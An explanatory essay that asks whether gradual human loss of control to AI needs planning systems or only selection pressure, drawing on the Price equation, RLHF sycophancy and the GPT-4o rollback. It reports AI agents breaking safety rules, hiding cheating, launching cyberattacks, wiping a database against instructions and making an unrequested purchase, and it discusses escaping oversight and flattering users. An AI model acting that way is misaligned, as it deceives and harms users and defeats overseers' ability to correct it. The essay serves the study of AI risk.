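# Does gradual loss of control to AI require systems that plan, or is selection pressure enough?

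## The objection that no chatbot intends harm

In a gradual loss of control scenario, people slowly lose the ability to steer or correct the systems that shape their lives, with no single moment when a machine takes over. Accounts of it usually start from optimisation, in which companies train AI systems, and choose between versions of them, by measures that only roughly track what people want. Researchers disagree about whether that could be enough to cause the loss of control, or whether some AI system would also have to plan it.

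Selection pressure, or selection for short, is any process that keeps or multiplies some variants more than others because of how they score, whether or not anyone foresees the result. In an A/B test, for example, a company gives two versions of a product to different users and keeps the one that scores better. Training a chatbot is also selection, because it consists of many small adjustments that make high-scoring replies more likely. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, as when thumbs-up ratings stand in for being helped. Proxy failure occurs when raising the proxy fails to improve what it stands for, or makes it worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes an example in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human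 evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate.

Planning is choosing actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them with a goal before trying them. A system that plans, or planning agent, would therefore act differently if it learned that its actions had different effects. A chess program would do so, but a moth at a lamp would not, no matter how much natural selection has shaped it.

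A sceptic can argue that to take control of anything, a system needs an aim that outlasts the conversation and some way of working towards it, and that a chatbot has neither. It answers a message, and once the conversation ends, nothing in the model is working towards a particular future state of the world. Some chatbots do flatter their users, and some are hard to stop using, but this is because people gave high ratings to replies that pleased them and the company trained on those ratings. On this view, a flattering chatbot is a bad product, like a slot machine, and societies have remedies for bad products, such as competition, consumer law and withdrawing the product. The sceptic concludes that such chatbots have no bearing on whether people will keep control of their institutions.

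Some of the literature supports this position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes present-day cases of unintended behaviour from loss of control, which would require AI systems to have much greater capabilities and use them in sophisticated ways against oversight. It also reports that some experts find catastrophic outcomes implausible, either because they think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also warn against "crying wolf" over events that fall short of loss of control.

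But the premise about aims covers only chatbots, and companies now also deploy agents, AI systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After examining the case, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that agents trained by today's methods can end up with their own goals, break safety rules they know about and hide what they have done. Earlier experimental evidence is weaker. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control from power-seeking AI "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality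 of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is small. A sceptic can still argue that an ordinary chatbot has no lasting aims, but can no longer argue this about every product that runs on the same models.

### Christiano's reply

The usual answer to the objection accepts that nobody intends harm and denies that this settles anything. Its best-known version is Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by an AI safety researcher. (Part II concerns AI systems that seek influence.)

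Christiano compares persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether her winning would help to create the kind of society he wants. Someone who wants to persuade Bob can try many approaches and see which ones work, or can build a model that predicts his behaviour and search for actions that lead to the vote. Both techniques are powerful because the result is easy to measure and arrives soon. Trial and error cannot achieve the second aim, because no quick result shows whether Bob was really helped. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it would lead to a good outcome. Goals with quick, measurable results are already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap, because it lets people search through a huge number of strategies for whatever scores best.

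He argues that people will try to harness this power by constructing proxies for what they care about, and that over time the proxies will diverge from what they stood for. In one of his examples, law enforcement works to reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security. Preventing crime is one way to do that, but eventually the numbers improve through a false sense of security, hidden failures, suppressed complaints, and the coercion of citizens. In another example, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and want to use the profits to affect the world, but they end up with advisers who manipulate them into thinking that they have done so. The investors better illustrate losing control, because they are still formally in charge of their money but can no longer find out what it does.

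Christiano agrees that people would notice and fix such problems for a while, by improving the proxies and adding ad hoc restrictions. But he claims that as the system grows more complex, the repair work becomes too hard for human reasoning, so it too comes to depend on trial and error and an easily measured objective. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. For some time people really are getting richer, and well-informed people honestly disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Human deliberation gradually loses its power to shape the future.

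Christiano supplies no data for this account, which describes what he thinks would happen if people fail at intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its user or owner wants. He did not present it as a forecast, and he wrote in the comments that his median outcome was enough success to avoid catastrophe. The claim most open to challenge is that people would fail to repair the damage, and commenters disputed it. One expected people to use improving AI to strengthen human reasoning, which would make the contest less lopsided. Another thought the halfway condition was unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would largely reverse things like click-maximising feeds, while people who had lost the power to reverse them would go on to lose nearly everything.

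The argument has another gap, because Part I removes malice but still relies on planning. Predicting Bob's behaviour and searching for the action that wins his vote is planning, and the later stages of the story feature "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". In a comment, Christiano described Part I as the case "where our only problem is specifying goals", which suggests capable systems competently pursuing the wrong thing. A system could plan far ahead to raise a satisfaction score without intending anyone harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor an intention to harm, but one of the mechanisms it proposes is a system that selects actions because they improve its prospects of completing a task, and such a system may well be a planner. Christiano's reply therefore answers the objection as people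 usually word it, in terms of intending harm, but leaves open whether selection could produce the same outcome without any planner.

### Harm and loss of control

Whether a flattering chatbot is relevant to loss of control depends partly on how the term is defined. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. It defined loss of control as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changes the test slightly, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control more loosely, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues point out that, read literally,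 this would include events that already happen.

Stix and colleagues' own solution is a taxonomy of degrees. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They sorted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The lowest degree, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, such as an imagined case in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure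 and resists removal. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the main case. Deviation is separated from the other two degrees by a threshold of about $1.4 billion in economic loss, which they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. They classified eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded and four as strict. None fell below the threshold, so they do not count deviation as loss of control, though they allow that some deviations may be early warnings.

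The sceptic is right about the chatbot by this standard. A model that flatters users is at most a deviation as long as its maker can withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025.

But the taxonomy suits sudden events better than slow declines. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", where it is hard to say when control was lost, but they leave human disempowerment outside their scope. Economic loss, their proxy for both severity and persistence, is also a poor measure of slow decline. People in Christiano's scenario are getting richer, so the loss of control would barely show up in economic losses for years.

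In a gradual scenario, it is more useful to ask whether people can still reverse the change. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it, and they note that people might remain alive and prosperous throughout. In their account, consequential authority passes to AI systems, human agency erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. They do not count delegation alone as disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Combined with the 2026 definition, this gives a workable boundary between harm and loss of control. A habit-forming app that millions of people regret using does harm, perhaps a great deal. A tax office that can neither check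 nor replace the software that sets its assessments has lost control of them, even if the assessments happen to be fair.

The *International AI Safety Report* also distinguishes between active and passive loss of control. In active scenarios, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive scenarios, which the 2025 edition describes more fully, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose. The 2026 edition keeps the distinction in a footnote but restricts its discussion of loss of control to active scenarios. It covers some similar passive scenarios in a separate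 section on human autonomy.

Uuk and colleagues also exclude passive pathways. The main assessments have thus examined these pathways least, including slow, undramatic loss of control, and the 2025 edition acknowledged how little they had been studied. When sceptics cite the many abilities that loss of control would require, such as deception, evading oversight and self-replication, they are describing requirements for active loss of control.

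A passive loss of control can still involve systems that plan. A ministry might hand its budget to a system that plans so well that nobody on the staff feels able to question it, and lose control as a result.

### Three questions and four places for a plan

The dispute runs together three questions that need separate answers:

1. Can selection alone cause harm?
2. Can selection alone cause a lasting loss of control?
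3. Will selection stay free of planners, or will it start to produce them?

The sceptic's own account of the flattering chatbot concedes that harm doesn't require intent, since the ratings rewarded flattery and nobody needed to want the result. Christiano's examples of the police and investors concern a condition that people cannot undo, which no number of harmful products will establish. Establishing it requires explaining why firms, voters and regulators who see the damage would be unwilling or unable to reverse it. Selection may also produce systems that plan. In Part II, Christiano argues that training could produce influence-seeking systems, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. If so, the sceptic could be right about today's chatbots, and right that selection alone never causes people to lose control permanently, and still have little reason to relax. Conversely, if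 selection alone can cause that loss, proving that no AI system has aims of its own would not remove the danger.

It also matters whose plan it is, because a remedy aimed at the wrong party will not work. The model is one possible planner. A chatbot would be planning if it flattered a user because it predicted that flattery would bring them back, but not if it did so because training had made flattering replies more likely. A single conversation may not show which kind of chatbot the user is talking to.

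The plan might instead belong to the company. Its staff choose the score, run the A/B tests, read the results and decide what to release. They may foresee that a version will be habit-forming and release it for that reason, or they may look only at the test results. Someone who calls the chatbot a badly designed product holds the company responsible but leaves open which of these happened.

Users also make plans, such as the campaigner who wants Bob's vote and has a goal and a forecast, whether or not the software does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a more extreme case, in which someone directs an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good.

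Finally, a plan might belong to a group of systems acting together. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio described AI agents from leading companies that had, against instructions, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. If the agents divided the work towards a shared goal, the group had a plan, even if no single agent held all of it. Christiano's millions of optimisers might have no shared plan. Each could pursue its own simple goal, and their efforts could still add up to resistance against reform, much as traders' separate decisions produce a price. Blocking one route and seeing whether the group finds another to the same end can help tell the cases apart, but this test can mislead because markets also find ways round obstacles without a common plan.

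## How selection produces behaviour that looks planned

Selection happens when versions of something differ (variation), some measure ranks them (scoring), and the scores affect which versions remain or multiply (retention or copying). A company is using selection if it writes ten greetings for its chatbot, counts how many users answer each one, and deletes the five with the lowest counts. The remaining greetings may well be warmer than the deleted ones. An outsider might guess that someone set out to make users feel welcome, although the staff looked only at the counts.

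The result depends on whether the process only keeps versions or also copies them. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, call these subset selection and generative selection. Subset selection only removes versions, so the company can never do better than the best of its ten greetings. Generative selection also copies the survivors with small changes. Over many rounds, the company can arrive at a greeting that nobody on the staff would have thought of writing.

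### The Price equation

The usual mathematical description of selection comes from George Price, an American chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London in the late 1960s. His equation gives the change in the average of a trait from one round to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait a version has. If z is 1 for a version that flatters and 0 for one that doesn't, the average z̄ is the share of versions that flatter, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. A version's relative success, w, is its share of the next round divided by its share of this one, so a version that doubles its share has a w of 2. The average of w is always 1.

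The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when versions with more of the trait tend to be more successful, and negative when they tend to be less so. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls it the selection term. The transmission term, E(w Δz), is the average difference in the trait between a version and its copies, weighted by each version's success. It covers every change that doesn't come from selection, such as an engineer toning down the flattery while copying a version.

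The derivation starts with the average trait after the round, which is the sum, over all versions, of the old share times w times the new trait value, z + Δz. Since w averages 1, subtracting the old average leaves the covariance plus the transmission term.

A trait therefore spreads by selection if it covaries with the score, and no term in the equation represents what anyone wanted or expected. Someone may still have intended the result, since the equation also holds for a dog breeder who chooses the parents of each litter with a plan in mind.

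Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and makes no prediction. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning football needs to know that, and that the equation likewise defines selection in general terms. Anyone who claims that selection made a chatbot flattering still has to show that versions differed in how much they flattered, that the more flattering ones scored better, and that the scores determined which versions were kept.

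### Training as reweighting

*What failure looks like* compares machine-learning training to competitive economies and natural ecosystems. Engineers adjust a single model in training, whereas natural selection acts on a population. Frank (2025) nonetheless derives both natural selection and gradient descent from Price's equation in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges a model's internal numbers in the direction that most improves its score. As the members of a population become nearly identical, the statistical link between trait and success becomes the slope that gradient descent follows. Frank presents this as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, so the shared mathematics doesn't guarantee that training and evolution will produce similar things.

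Chatbot training also contains a more literal population, namely all the replies that the model might give to a message, each with its own probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that earned high rewards. When the reward comes from human feedback, engineers usually train a second model to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, partly to keep the language sensible. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, multiplied by a number β (beta). The best policy, meaning the set of probabilities with the highest average reward after the penalty, has a simple form:

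new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

The factor exp(reward/β) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power reward/β, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A small β means a weak penalty and strong selection. The exponential appears because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and old probability. At the optimum, shifting probability from one reply to another can't improve the total, which requires that logarithm to equal reward/β plus a constant that is the same for every reply.

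*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and control theory, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as a way of updating beliefs, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula applies equally when the reward comes from an automatic check of correctness.

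Suppose that the starting model flatters in 1% of its replies, that each flattering reply earns 0.5 more reward than any other reply, and that β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds go from 1:99 to 148:99, so the share of flattering replies rises to about 60%. If β were 0.2, the share would reach only 11%. An engineer who halves β from 0.1 to 0.05 to get more reward could raise the share above 99% without having thought about flattery.

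This is Price's equation without the transmission term. The relative success w is about 60 for a flattering reply and 0.4 for any other. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in general that training changes a trait's frequency by the trait's covariance with the exponential weight, divided by Z. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) They apply this result to sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong.

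Shapira and colleagues show that optimisation amplifies a bias but doesn't create it. The starting model must sometimes agree with mistaken users, and the reward must favour agreement. If the model almost always corrects a certain mistake, there is little variation to select from and the effect nearly vanishes. Strong selection can also reverse the direction of change, because a few sycophantic replies with extremely high rewards may outweigh many with low rewards. When the researchers scored replies to users' mistakes with publicly available reward models, agreement received a higher average reward than correction for roughly 30–40% of prompts.

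They also derive the smallest correction that stops the amplification: subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies. In the flattery example, the penalty would be exactly 0.5. Applying it requires a reliable detector of flattery, so somebody has to know what to look for. Real training only approximates the formula, because companies learn the reward from a limited number of comparisons and have limited computing power.

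Selection can act on replies without any training. A company can have the model write many drafts and show the user the one with the highest reward. If 1% of drafts are flattering and a flattering draft always gets the highest reward, choosing from 91 drafts makes about 60% of the displayed replies flattering.

### Repeated product tests

In a simple A/B test, the winning version takes over at once. A company that runs many versions side by side can move users gradually towards those that score well. Suppose 1% of users start with a flattering version and the rest with a plain one, and each round raises the odds of having a flattering version by 5%. For half of users to have one, the odds must grow 99-fold, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 94 rounds. At one round a week, that is less than two years. The training run in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 148, the same increase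 as just over 100 such rounds.

In this hypothetical example, the company scores versions by how many users return the next day, which is 42% for flattering versions and 40% for plain ones. It doesn't collect a measure of welfare, the share of users who get sound advice, which is 60% for the flattering versions and 70% for the plain ones.

| Rounds | Users with a flattering version | Users who return | Users who get sound advice |
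|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 40.0% | 69.9% |
| 47 | 9% | 40.2% | 69.1% |
| 94 | 50% | 41.0% | 65.0% |
| 141 | 91% | 41.8% | 60.9% |
| 188 | 99% | 42.0% | 60.1% |

Every round improves the company's number, but by the end nearly 10% of users have lost the sound advice they would have had. In Price's equation, sound advice takes the place of z, and its average falls because it covaries negatively with success. In the first round, the share of users with a flattering version rises only from 1% to 1.05%, a change too small for a survey of advice quality to detect. Near the midpoint, where users' versions differ most, the same 5% advantage adds 1.2 percentage points a round.

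These figures hold only if the advantage stays constant. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes that the equation in its abstract form doesn't contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds. If users tire of flattery once it is widespread, the advantage will shrink and the trait may stop spreading.

If staff repair 2% of the flattering versions in every round by removing the flattery, the flattering share settles at about 58% instead of approaching 100%. To stop flattery from spreading at all, they would have to repair almost 5% per round. Commenters disagreed with Christiano about whether people would keep up with repairs. In this simple model, that depends on whether staff remove flattery faster than selection spreads it.

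The loss of welfare was an assumption too, and a rising proxy doesn't always reduce welfare. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model in which the proxy leaves out some of what people value and resources are limited. In one example, people value happiness (x) and beauty (y) equally, and can have any combination for which 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The highest possible total, x + y, is 6.64, with 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness alone drives beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for people who started with 3 of each but a slight gain for people who started with 2 of each. In another of Neth's examples, maximising the proxy also maximises what people value. Neth also discusses a theorem that, under certain assumptions, the omitted goods eventually fall to their lowest possible level, but it doesn't establish how quickly they fall or how bad that level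 is. Whether flattery harms users therefore has to be measured.

### Firms that happen to do what pays

Economists have applied similar reasoning to markets. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected to the standard assumption that firms maximise profit, because owners facing an uncertain future can't know which action would do so. He argued that economists can still predict what kinds of firms they will find, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners' reasons for acting as they did. A firm doesn't have to maximise profit to survive. It only has to do better than its competitors.

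Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Travellers on the other roads soon run out of petrol, and an observer might credit those still moving with foresight. If the petrol supply moves to another road, some of the stranded travellers can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

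He gave a more realistic example about wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labour relative to capital now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive. The average firm therefore ends up using less labour, and a researcher who only asked employers about their decisions would miss the reason.

In Alchian's fuller account, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection. Managers copy what successful firms have in common, often without knowing which feature brought the success, and they sometimes innovate by copying badly. A chatbot company could end up with a flattering chatbot by copying a rival's style because the rival is popular.

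Alchian accepted that owners plan, but held that motivation and foresight are sufficient for the outcome, not necessary. He also warned against reading too much into survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair stopping when the players are level again, about a hundred pairs will still be playing after ten years of eight-hour days. Some old firms may likewise have survived by chance rather than because of any trait.

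Blume and Easley (2007) open their survey, *Market Competition and Selection*, with a passage from Alchian, then observe that most economic models still assume extreme rationality. Elster objects more generally to borrowing from biology. In *Ulysses and the Sirens*, he argues that societies have no general mechanism comparable to natural selection, so one can't assume that a practice persists because of its useful side effects without identifying the mechanism in each case. Alchian can identify one for markets in which firms that lose money close. His argument is weaker for an AI company whose investors cover its losses for years, and weaker still for a ministry, which earns no profits and rarely closes.

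### A test for agency

Selection keeps versions of a system because of their effects, so its products can look like the work of a planner. Elster notes that nature's solutions to structural problems are often strikingly close to those an engineer would choose. One test for planning is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

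The paper's main illustration is a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and goes the opposite way from the one it chose. Choosing right therefore gets it the cheese 70% of the time, and choosing left 30%. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse is aware of this, it will choose left instead. By making many such changes, an experimenter can work out which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

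Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whether something is an agent depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a trained model that no longer learns is generally not an agent, but the training process is, because training in a changed world would produce different behaviour.

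The test can't separate planning from selection on its own. Training passes it, even though training works by trying replies and scoring them, and the mouse may also learn where the cheese is through repeated trials. To detect planning, the experimenter also has to tell the system that its actions now have different effects, then check whether it changes its behaviour before it receives any new scores.

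Even after training has ended, telling a chatbot that an action's effects have changed may alter its next reply. The chatbot might have worked out the consequences, or it might have a trained habit of going along with whatever the prompt suggests. The test is more informative if the change is so unusual that training could not have rewarded the right response to it.

Drawing a system's boundary in the wrong place can make it look safer than it is. Some researchers worry that recommendation software nudges people towards extreme views because people with those views click more predictably. One proposed remedy was to reward the software for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers commonly build such a model from past click data. A change in how people respond to recommendations would then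 change the model's predictions, which would change what the software learns to recommend. The whole system, including the model, would still be adapting to its own influence on people.

### What selection misses without foresight

A planner can choose an act that nobody has ever tried if it predicts the consequences well enough. Selection can favour an act only after it has occurred. Suppose the starting model would give a certain brilliant reply with a probability of one in a trillion. The reward advantage that took flattery from 1% to 60% would raise this probability to about 148 in a trillion, and only if training first found the reply, which would take the model about a trillion attempts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the limit in general terms. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the replies with the highest reward among those the starting model supports,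 and the probability of a particular text can be extremely small. Generative selection reaches further because each round builds on the last, but every version along the way has to do well enough to survive.

Early losses are a second obstacle. Elster describes natural selection as a "locally maximizing machine" that accepts a mutation only if it brings an immediate benefit. It can't turn down a good mutation in order to accept a better one later, or accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can crawl to the top of one rock, but it might have to climb down first to reach the top of the mound.

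How much this restricts AI training depends on when the system is scored. A program that learns chess from the results of whole games can learn to sacrifice a piece, because the score for the game reflects both the sacrifice and the eventual win. But a version of a chatbot that lost some users in the first month by telling them unwelcome truths, and earned the trust of the rest over a year, would fail a two-week product test. The company would drop it before the benefit appeared. Training methods that take large or random steps can also get past small obstacles. Elster accepts that chance sometimes does the same in nature, when a structure turns out to be useful for something other than its original function.

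Planning and selection respond differently to the announcement of a new rule. Suppose a regulator says in June that it will fine companies for flattering chatbot replies from January. A planner that understands the announcement and wants to avoid fines can change its behaviour in December. A process that selects replies by their current score will keep favouring flattery until the fines lower that score. In practice, the company's staff would probably read the announcement and alter the reward in advance, so the chatbot's behaviour would change in time because the staff had planned ahead.

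### Acts with only one chance

For selection to shape an act, some version of a system has to perform it, the act has to affect that version's score, and the score has to affect later versions. Suppose that an AI system could permanently disable every means people have of correcting it. Before the first attempt, no version has done this, so versions don't vary in this act and its covariance with success is zero. If the attempt fails, people will presumably shut the system down, and if it succeeds, the scores people give no longer affect later versions. *How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) states the underlying principle for biology, that selection can't favour a trait for benefits that have not yet occurred.

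This limit applies only to acts that are unique in the whole population. Each animal dies once, but many animals have met predators, and those that fled in time left more offspring. If a thousand companies each ran a system that had one chance to escape its owner's oversight, and the systems that escaped multiplied, selection could favour the traits that helped them escape.

A natural reply is that training selects general skills, which may explain an act that never came up in training. Elster similarly argues that natural selection explains the general human capacity for solving problems, and that this capacity explains what people do with it on a given occasion. A person can therefore design a bridge even if no ancestor survived by designing one.

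Computer simulations show that selection can prepare organisms for conditions they have never met. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved logic circuits and simulated RNA structures under goals that changed from time to time but always combined the same subgoals. The evolved circuits and structures adapted rapidly to new goals that combined those subgoals differently.

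Kouvaris and colleagues investigated when this works. They simulated networks of genes that develop into patterns, drawn as insects with or without features such as wings and antennae. The patterns belonged to a family of eight, but selection favoured only three of them. In noisy environments, or when a fitness penalty on connections between genes kept the networks simple, the networks also produced members of the family that selection had never favoured. Without these conditions, selection tended to over-fit, as machine-learning systems do when they memorise training examples. The networks reproduced past targets and lost the variety they would have needed for new ones. Changing the target too quickly or too slowly also gave worse results.

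The simulations therefore support the reply up to a point. Their new targets were new combinations of familiar parts, and an attempt to escape human control might be one too. It could combine persuading people, writing software and concealing mistakes, each of which training may have rewarded many times. But a network that can produce several related patterns still needs further selection to settle on the one that suits a new environment. If the system has only one chance to act, there is no room for further selection, and it has to combine the right parts at the first attempt. A system relying on trained habits might do this by luck, or because the situation closely resembles earlier ones. A system could do it more dependably by planning, which means predicting where each combination would lead and choosing among them.

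## The GPT-4o update and who decided to release it

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. On 25 April 2025 its maker, OpenAI, finished releasing an update that made it markedly sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI published an explanation, and journalists later interviewed its staff, so unlike in most cases, we can separate the effects of selection from what people foresaw and decided.

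### From the thumbs-up button to the rollback

OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI updates its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for things such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People made this decision for a sensible reason, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

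Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so training on the new signal selected for them. OpenAI also believes that adding this signal and making several other changes, including to the model's memory and training data, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

This could happen even if every change looked harmless by itself. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main signal takes 0.3 off the reward for a flattering reply and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the total weight, flattery lowers the reward by 0.14 overall, and training suppresses it. Above 37.5%, flattery raises the reward, by 0.02 at 40%, and training starts to spread it. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight towards what users like would therefore leave flattery suppressed when tested separately but encourage it when combined. OpenAI tested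 its changes separately before combining them, and reported that each had looked beneficial.

OpenAI then compared finished versions of the model, which was selection again, this time between versions instead of replies. The update did well in offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in A/B tests with a small number of users. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used. If training on a measure causes a problem, a test that relies on the same measure is unlikely to reveal it.

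OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

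OpenAI's managers then gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' impressions. People made this decision, but an automatic rule that released whichever version won the A/B test would have had the same result.

The rollback is harder to attribute to selection, because staff overruled a version that had won its tests. After two days of watching how people used the update, they concluded that something was wrong. On the Sunday night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on the Monday they began restoring the previous version. OpenAI admitted in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

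### What the staff knew

For an investigation published in November 2025, the *New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. Engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B tests, where users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

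The newspaper's account of the warning is more specific than the company's. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH tried too hard to keep conversations going and gave users too much approval. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's statement that nobody flagged sycophancy could still be true of its formal hands-on testing. But if the employees are right, people at the company had identified the problem before the release.

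The rollback also left some of the sycophancy in place, because OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, that was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI took three days to act on flattery so absurd that users mocked it in public, and more than three months to replace the version with the milder kind. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expected people to repair such problems for a while. OpenAI did so here, and acted fastest where the damage was easiest to see.

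Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to the chatbot about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. We can't tell from these cases how often such crises happen or how many of the people would have been ill anyway. HH can't account for most of the cases, because it was in general use for only a few days. If ChatGPT contributed, the versions in use through the spring and summer matter more than HH.

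OpenAI had some evidence of its own from a study with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although people who were already struggling may have used it more. The safety researchers considered prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and that the idea lapsed for months. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at the company, had tested an earlier model in 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing advice about eating disorders and suicide. She told the newspaper that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

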